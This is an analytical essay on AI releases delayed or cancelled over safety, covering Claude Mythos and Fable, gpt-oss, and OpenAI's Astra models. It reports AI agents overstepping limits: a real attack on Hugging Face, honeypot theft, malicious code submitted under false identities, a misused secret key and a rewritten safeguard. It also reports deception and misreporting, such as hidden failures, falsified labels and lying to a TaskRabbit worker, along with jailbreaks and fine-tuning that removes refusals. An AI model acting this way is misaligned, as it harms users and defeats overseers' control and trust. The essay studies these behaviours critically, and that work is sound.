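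The objection is therefore largely right about finding flaws, but much weaker about developing exploits, at which Opus 4.6 had nearly always failed. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say this skill was one of the main reasons for the limited release, and that they worried most about the model's ability to combine steps into a complete attack. Building exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is why Mythos Preview raised relatively few false alarms, which saves maintainers time, their scarcest resource.

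### Claude Fable 5, the public version

Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. It sold the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. It also passed on requests that might help someone copy the model by training another on its answers. According to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), at least 95% of sessions never triggered this switch.

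The arrangement resembles OpenAI's use of Voice Engine in ChatGPT, but OpenAI could withhold voice cloning by supplying the voices itself. Anthropic had to judge the purpose of each request from its wording, even though a program's owner and an attacker may both ask the model to find flaws in it.

The timing makes it unclear how ready the safeguards were. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the strong safeguards needed for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. Testers had been trying to break Fable's safeguards for weeks by then, so the company may have been waiting for their results. It may also have settled for weaker safeguards than it first had in mind.

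On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for every customer. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen a demonstration that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic said that nobody had found a method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking skills, but that somebody probably would one day. It therefore aimed to make ways around its safeguards narrow or expensive, and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks.

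This withdrawal was the government's decision, unlike OpenAI's reversal of the ChatGPT update. Defenders lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Anthropic later restored it to a group of US organisations with the government's approval. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that an improved version, Fable 5.1, was generally available by 1 September. Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners.

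Access for defenders then became wider and cheaper. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-level verification programme, to which security teams could apply rather than wait for an invitation. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, the same month the company delayed its next model. Prices for Mythos 5.2 started at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Anthropic had set for Mythos Preview once the credits ran out.

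### Rival models and the open-weight gap

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month as Mythos Preview, and older public models were probably close enough to it at finding flaws that Anthropic's restriction did little to delay public access to an equivalent. Epoch AI rated GPT-5.5 well behind at building exploits, but later closed models surpassed Mythos Preview at that too. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built for cybersecurity later scored 61%, though on a different set of tasks.

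An open-weight equivalent would be harder to control. In June 2026 two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, however, found a gap, with GLM-5.2 matching closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and almost seven months earlier on simulated network attacks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper, with one long attempt at a simulated attack costing about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the testers.

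On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best of the open-weight models was GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had held back for two weeks in August. Six to seven months before August was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so GLM-5.3 was probably not yet its equal. If so, more than six months after Anthropic's decision, nobody could yet download a model that matched Mythos Preview.

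If open models lag by six to seven months, the first downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026, counting from April. It could easily come later, because Mythos Preview was far above the trend, and AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict when open models would repeat that jump.

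## Launches delayed for safety work, 2022 to 2025

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview because attackers might misuse it. Four years earlier, it had held back its first Claude model out of concern over how rival companies might respond. That delay and three by OpenAI lasted between one month and almost a year, and all four ended in ordinary releases.

| Model or feature | Trained, or first due | Released | Reasons the company gave |
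|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Trained in spring or summer 2022 | March 2023 | Safety research, fear of starting a race |
| GPT-4 | Trained by August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | Safety work, fear of speeding up a race |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | Due in late June 2024 | 30 July 2024, to a small group | Refusal of certain content, user experience, server capacity |
| gpt-oss | Due in June 2025 | 5 August 2025 | A research advance, then more safety tests |

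Claude and GPT-4 are looser examples of postponement than the others, because neither company had announced a launch date.

### Claude, 2022 to March 2023

Anthropic was about a year old and had roughly 50 employees when it finished the first version of Claude. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says it trained the model in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, dates the end of training to that summer, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The two accounts may refer to different versions.

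The company feared starting a race. If one developer releases a chatbot much better than anything on sale, its rivals risk losing customers and investors, so they bring their own launches forward. Testing is easy to shorten because customers can't see it. The first developer then has to hurry its next model too. The early chatbots might do little damage, but the habit of rushing could carry over to much more dangerous models.

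Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI companies' decisions about when to release models to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners would do better if both stayed silent, but each gains by betraying the other. AI companies might all prefer that everyone test carefully, yet each can gain by releasing early. A company that waits alone can avoid starting the race itself, but it doesn't remove the others' incentive to release early.

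ChatGPT's launch largely removed Anthropic's reason for delaying Claude. By March 2023 the company had begun deploying Claude, explaining that the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. A delay over misuse is different, because the danger remains after a rival releases a model with the same ability.

In February 2026, according to NDTV, Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months" from the decision to delay Claude and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. The gain would be the three to eight months between the end of Claude's training and ChatGPT's launch. This assumes that Claude would have set off a race as ChatGPT did, but a little-known start-up might have attracted far less attention. Amodei told Perrigo that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

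Most of what the public knows about this delay comes from Anthropic, which benefits from its reputation for caution. Its account is more believable because Perrigo estimates that waiting probably cost the company billions of dollars. Some critics object that Anthropic still adds to the competitive pressure by building models as capable as its rivals'. The 2022 delay only partly answers this objection, because it postponed Anthropic's entry into the market by less than a year.

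### GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5. The company spent about seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, describes how the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to try to get harmful results from early versions of the model. It eventually recruited more than 50, in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risks, law and education. When they looked for information relevant to unconventional weapons, GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours compared with a search engine, although its answers were often vague or wrong. OpenAI used the experts' findings to collect more training data, including examples that taught the model to refuse requests for dangerous chemicals.

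The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC nevertheless found the model ineffective at the whole task. The result offers limited reassurance because ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills.

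OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably. A copy of the model used written rules to classify GPT-4's answers into categories such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, harmful content and a safe answer. The training software then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For example, an early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one warned about smoking and then listed several options.

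OpenAI gave its models sentence fragments from the web to continue, and GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures don't show how much the seven months of work achieved, because the comparison leaves out GPT-4 as it was in August 2022.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI was worried about a race, and it gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. It also asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might affect the speed of AI development. They predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI released the model without waiting the extra six months.

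No rival released a model equivalent to GPT-4 while OpenAI delayed its launch. Meta released Galactica and Llama during that time, but neither was close. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and the best language model from outside OpenAI scored 70.7% under the same conditions. OpenAI could therefore wait with little risk of losing its lead. Some people in India may have used GPT-4 before the launch, in Microsoft's disputed Bing test.

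### ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, June and July 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice mode for ChatGPT that could sing, read stories dramatically and let users interrupt it. The feature used GPT-4o, which takes in and produces sound with a single network and replies in about a third of a second on average. OpenAI planned to release the voice mode to a small group of paying customers in late June.

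On 25 June 2024, OpenAI postponed its trial of advanced Voice Mode by a month, according to 9to5Google (2024). The company's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, attributed the delay partly to improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", and partly to improving the user experience and preparing its servers to give millions of people replies in real time. The trial began on 30 July (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode*, 2024).

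OpenAI said more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had helped check the feature, according to Axios (2024). They did most of this work before the extra month. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, says they had access from early March to late June. In the last of four phases, 65 of them used the voice mode in the iPhone app, much as customers would.

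The system card also disclosed that, in rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The model was probably continuing the audio it had just received, as VALL-E is designed to do. OpenAI had made Voice Engine safer by supplying all the voice samples itself, but that precaution is not enough for a model that takes speech as input, because everything users say gives it another sample.

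OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use only preset voices and added a second program that checks the voice as the model speaks. If the voice differs from the chosen preset, the program blocks the output and ends the conversation. In OpenAI's tests, the program caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false, so it would also end some conversations by mistake. OpenAI did not say when it found the fault or whether the fault contributed to the delay.

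On 3 July, before the trial began, the French laboratory Kyutai introduced Moshi, a rival voice assistant that its chief executive called the "first real-time voice AI assistant released", according to Fortune (2024). Moshi was an experimental prototype built on a fairly small language model, so it was equivalent to GPT-4o for quick spoken conversation but probably not in wider abilities. The hosted version appeared eight days after the postponement. Kyutai released the weights for download on 18 September, almost three months after the postponement.

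### OpenAI's open-weight model, June to August 2025

OpenAI planned to release an open-weight language model in June 2025, its first since GPT-2. On 10 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to later in the summer, saying that the researchers had achieved something unexpected and that the result would be worth the wait. On 11 July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again, this time saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that it could not take the weights back after release. OpenAI released the model, called gpt-oss, on 5 August in two sizes.

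Developers often test an open model by checking whether it refuses dangerous requests. But anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did what a capable attacker might do. They imagined an attacker who had experts, good training software and several million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make dangerous versions of the larger gpt-oss model:

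1. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions. These included laboratory instructions into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges, with a command line and a web browser.

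The team compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
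| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not tested |

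Fine-tuning greatly raised gpt-oss's scores on some biology tests. The ordinary model scored zero on questions requiring long answers because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' estimated 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved very little. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The version trained for hacking didn't try the browser in 74% of attempts, and web pages helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too soon, which training on a few hundred hacking challenges was unlikely to fix.

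According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. Because the team had removed the refusals so easily, the case for release depended on the altered model's limited capabilities.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and rivals' releases affected the answer. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 11 July, the day of the second postponement, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking followed later that month. The SecureBio tests were already complete, so Wallace and colleagues included the two models only in OpenAI's own biology tests. At least some of the comparisons therefore took place during the delay.

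Kimi K2 roughly matched even the fine-tuned gpt-oss on practical knowledge. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss in June, it might have been clearly ahead of every other open model on that test. The delay reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss even though the model itself didn't change. Wallace and colleagues recommend also considering a model's absolute risk.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. The team did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But it also used small training sets and simple software tools, and it did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so a more determined attacker might make the model more capable than the team did.

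### Telling safety from other reasons

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a company's stated safety reasons. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on schedule in May 2024, the month before it postponed the model's voice mode. Some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new test for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date, according to three anonymous people quoted in a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

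OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4o took a single week, according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team admitted that this was "just not the best way to do it". According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its safety team but denied cutting corners. A later Windows Central article cited a source who said OpenAI's testing had become less thorough, and noted that testers had been given up to six months with GPT-4.

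OpenAI kept GPT-4o's launch date although the safety team wanted more time. It postponed the voice mode trial when the feature needed better refusals, more servers and a better user experience. The work on refusals may have been necessary, but outsiders cannot tell whether it alone would have delayed the trial.

Competition is also hard to separate from safety, because it can lead a company to delay a launch or to hurry it. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited the danger of a race as a reason for taking longer to launch, and cited both competition and safety as reasons for keeping the model's size and training methods secret. OpenAI's large lead also meant that it had little to lose by waiting. By March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 was ahead of GPT-4 by some measures, so OpenAI had more to lose by waiting when it launched GPT-4o that May.

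OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason for the second gpt-oss delay, which was to see how its model compared with Kimi K2 before releasing it. But it published what it tested, how the model scored and which threshold it used, so outsiders can check whether the results support the release, even if they can't tell exactly why Altman moved the date. They can check much less about the voice mode delay, because OpenAI never said how well the model refused harmful content in June or how much it had to improve before the trial could begin.

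## OpenAI's Astra models, one postponed and one cancelled

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 to find out what attackers could do with it. When it delayed GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026, it was also worried about what the model might do without an attacker involved. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled it on 28 September because tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authority and report its actions truthfully.

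### The July break-in and the training pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that some of these agents planned and carried out a real attack on Hugging Face. GPT-6 Astra was still in training and was not involved, but OpenAI stopped part of its training.

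OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training runs, including some of Astra's. During the pause, OpenAI isolated its training machines, restricted their network connections and extended its monitoring. It also strengthened its alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers and users intend. OpenAI then resumed small-scale work under stricter controls, but kept some larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

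The larger runs used reinforcement learning, during which a model may already have tools and a network connection. A model with that access can do damage months before its release, so pausing the training reduced a danger that delaying the launch would not have reduced.

OpenAI also tested in retrospect whether the safeguards it applied to customers' use would have prevented the break-in, and concluded that they would have. If so, other companies had been less protected from OpenAI's own experiments than the public was from its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how it closed that gap. Monitoring software covered all internal use of Astra with tools and alerted staff who could stop the work. New versions also had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before employees could use them widely as coding agents.

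### What "Critical" means

On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying the model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI then thought Astra might reach the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, and by 1 September it had decided that Astra did. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. The company had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, only that February.

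A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working exploits for them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model until then. During the new test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

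Astra, working with experts, also attacked a well-protected browser and operating system. It built a web page that, when opened, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra could break into some of the best-defended software in common use. It is weaker evidence that Astra meets the "many" in the definition, since the published examples cover only browser software and one operating system. OpenAI's rating was therefore probably based partly on caution as well as on test results. That seems right, because a rating that is too low would be a much worse mistake than one that is too high, which would delay the model by some weeks and annoy some customers.

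The rating obliged OpenAI to guard against misuse of Astra and against harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic had kept all of Claude Mythos Preview from the public for similar reasons, but OpenAI put the rest of Astra on general sale. Access began on 3 September with a limited number of organisations and widened to paying customers over the following days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence.

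The length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI wrote of "several weeks" without saying when it would otherwise have released the model. The release came 27 days after the Axios report. By that measure, the delay was about as long as the one to ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024, though it achieved far more.

### Refusing attackers

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to misuse with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it has been trained to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

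The improvement is probably real. Half the prompts in the system card's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra could not have done well simply by learning to recognise them. However, the attacking models had written their prompts to defeat older OpenAI models, so those models' low scores partly reflect how OpenAI chose the prompts. The gap between 59% and 91.5% may therefore exaggerate how much harder Astra is to trick in general.

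Nor does 91.5% mean that an attacker fails nine times out of ten and gives up. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83

Real attempts are not independent, because some prompts work nearly every time and others never do, but persistence clearly helps the attacker. The system card's jailbreak tests leave out the additional software that looks for signs of abuse when customers use Astra, so the score measures one layer of the defence. OpenAI also ran a tougher test, in which a model succeeds only if it resists every attempt in a series, and Astra beat earlier models on that test too.

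### A test modelled on the break-in

The other headline figure comes from a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. In an ordinary ExploitGym exercise, the model must break into a target and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it got in. OpenAI picked the hardest exercises, some of them perhaps impossible, and hid a second copy of the flag in the surrounding computer systems, which the model had no permission to attack. One hiding place was an internal store of software packages, which had a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Stealing the flag from there took real effort but was easier than solving the exercise.

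This kind of hiding place is called a honeypot. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. Astra solved only 1.3% of the exercises legitimately and failed the rest without cheating, which is what OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI has published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on what appears to be the same test: 56% in *Path to Astra*, 55.4% in the system card, and 48% in the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. Different settings may explain the discrepancy, which makes little difference to the comparison because Astra's figure is zero in all three sources.

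This is a good test because OpenAI did not train Astra on honeypots like these. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the result suggests that this training carried over to a new situation. But the test covered only two planted services in unusually difficult hacking exercises. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Astra's reasoning also often considered whether the exercise was impossible on purpose, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

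The UK's AISI ran a test based on a similar idea, and Astra did worse. AISI put the model in a simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some of them, it invented false identities, made useful contributions to an open-source project to win its developers' trust, and then submitted malicious code. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

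The two tests suggest that Astra was good at obeying explicit boundaries but less good at inferring unstated ones. This matters outside hacking exercises because people seldom list everything they don't want an assistant to do. AISI could not tell how far Astra's behaviour depended on its frequent, correct suspicion that the environment was fake.

### Scope and honesty in ordinary work

OpenAI's other tests put Astra in more everyday situations. The table shows how often each model failed.

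| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol, % | GPT-6 Astra, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying or getting around a safety check's refusal | 5 | 0 |
| Warnings at work | Looking for a way around a barrier such as "access denied" | 64 | 19 |
| Message board | Following improper instructions left for AI agents | 52 | 0 |
| Office software, no rules on asking first | Unauthorised purchases, leaked data and other unintended results | 18.8 | 3.4 |
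| Office software, with those rules | The same | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Astra also reported its work more truthfully than GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have run a check it had not run. When OpenAI switched off the search tool in a task that needed web search, Sol was ten times as likely to answer without mentioning that the tool was unavailable.

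Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it had to think. Apollo had only three days with the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

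The most realistic check used 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI replayed each task up to the last step, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each finish it in a simulation. Monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour, of a kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's rate was about one task in 1,600. At that rate, a company that gave its agents a million tasks would see more than 600 such incidents. In one of the 34 runs, a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live.

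Astra's reasoning also became harder to monitor than that of earlier models, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged on the day of the launch.

GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had reasonable grounds for releasing it. It also set the standard for the next version.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In OpenAI's internal tests, it was worse than its predecessor at staying within authorised scope (doing only what the user has asked for or would clearly allow) and at reporting truthfully what it had done. Gangwar adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

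Exceeding permissions and misreporting work are each more dangerous when combined with the other. Suppose an agent cannot finish a repair because it lacks permission to change a database. If it finds an administrator's password and uses it, but admits this in its report, the user can change the password and check for damage. If it stays within its permissions but falsely reports success, the user finds out when the repair doesn't work. If it uses the password and conceals this in its report, the repair works and the user has no reason to suspect that a password was misused.

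Both faults matter more when an agent works more independently. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of overstepping at each action, a person who checks its work every 10 actions faces a 1% chance that it has overstepped since the last check. If the agent takes 200 actions between checks, the chance rises to 18%. The person also depends far more on the agent's own summary, because few people will read a record of 200 actions. A model sold on its ability to work alone therefore needs to do better on scope and honesty than its predecessor, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse.

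The cancellation was also a rare public example of OpenAI keeping the promise it made after the sycophantic ChatGPT update, that problems with a model's behaviour could block its launch.

### Cancelled or delayed?

News reports variously described GPT-6.1 Astra's release as cancelled or delayed. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) used "drops" in its headline and "delayed" in its summary. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release because the model did not meet safety standards.

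Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed abandoning the launch, and gave the concerns about authorised limits and accurate reporting as the reason. OpenAI cancelled this version, and the next Astra model it released to the public had a different number.

OpenAI did not cancel the smaller models in the series. Parikh's study of sycophancy included GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Terra went through the same kinds of test as GPT-6 Astra, including the blocked command, the warnings and the honeypot. OpenAI apparently thought that only the largest model had the faults, or at least that only the largest model's faults were serious enough to stop a launch.

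### GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, together with a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra had the same Critical rating in cybersecurity as GPT-6 Astra. According to the system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, OpenAI's category for models that can help build better AI.

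The successor seems to have reversed the decline on scope. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, relays one of the card's main findings, that both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those in which the model works as an agent. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse.

The problems with honest reporting were only partly fixed. The GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent might fix a program, find that it cannot run two of the tests because a database is unreachable, and report only that the fix is in place. The report is true, but it leads the user to believe that the program has passed its tests.

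The New Stack, a technology news site, reported that in OpenAI's own tests GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, points out that the headline does not name the model used for comparison. It is most likely GPT-6 Astra, since the card's other comparisons are with that model. Owen advises running the tests and reading the changes before accepting the model's statement that a job is finished.

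OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with this fault even though it already knew how to measure the problem. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's card for an update to two smaller models, includes a test with the same name. OpenAI published the card on 7 October, almost six weeks before the launch.

That decision is hard to reconcile with the one in September unless GPT-6.1 Astra was considerably worse. It may well have been, since trying to deceive testers is worse than leaving something out, and GPT-6.1 Astra had also failed on scope. But OpenAI's public system cards cover models it has deployed, and without one for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell what standard OpenAI applied or how far short the model fell.

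### A delay of seven weeks, or less

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the cancellation. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers got a new Astra model 17 to 47 days later than planned, but a better one. In the meantime they still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra grew out of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Seven weeks is a short time to train and test a model of this size, so OpenAI probably reused much of its earlier work. The large training run that it restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra and could have contributed to either model. OpenAI may have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra with further training and released it under a new name, or it may have abandoned that model and released one it had built separately.

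Commercially, the cancellation amounted to a short delay. It did somewhat more for safety, because the public never got the version that overstepped its limits and OpenAI used the time to bring that behaviour back to its earlier level. OpenAI did not get the same result on honesty, and dishonesty makes a model's other faults harder to find.

### Doubts about the pauses and the motive

Mowshowitz doubts that the earlier level was good enough, because he thought GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned". He also argues that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In his view, OpenAI is losing ground if a new model only matches the old one's scores. He makes a persuasive case that test scores make models look better aligned than they are, but his argument doesn't establish by how much, and it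 would apply to good scores from any company's model.

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing whatever an automatic grader will reward, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz judged users' reactions mostly negative. Sam Altman partly agreed at the launch, writing that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". That phrase understates the problem, because an agent that conceals its failures is unpleasant to work with but, more importantly, hard to supervise.

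A temporary pause by one company also has limits. During its two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI made badly needed improvements to its security and monitoring, but no other developer had to do the same. In mid-September, while disclosing more cases of models misbehaving in testing, OpenAI itself doubted that the industry had solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. Anthropic had gone further in June by calling for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios, and it delayed its own next model in November.

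OpenAI has shown little sign of slowing its releases, though its September statement seemed to call for a slower pace. It released at least six new models between 3 September and 17 November, including smaller ones. The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would have been another launch that autumn.

There are also reasons to doubt OpenAI's motive. Gizchina found the decision strange coming from OpenAI. The company gave up little by cancelling the model, because it already had the new GPT-6 Astra to sell and had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before. It also had an interest in looking careful, since its agents had broken into another company two months earlier. And businesses do not want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports the result, so OpenAI might have cancelled the model as a bad product even if it had no concern about safety.

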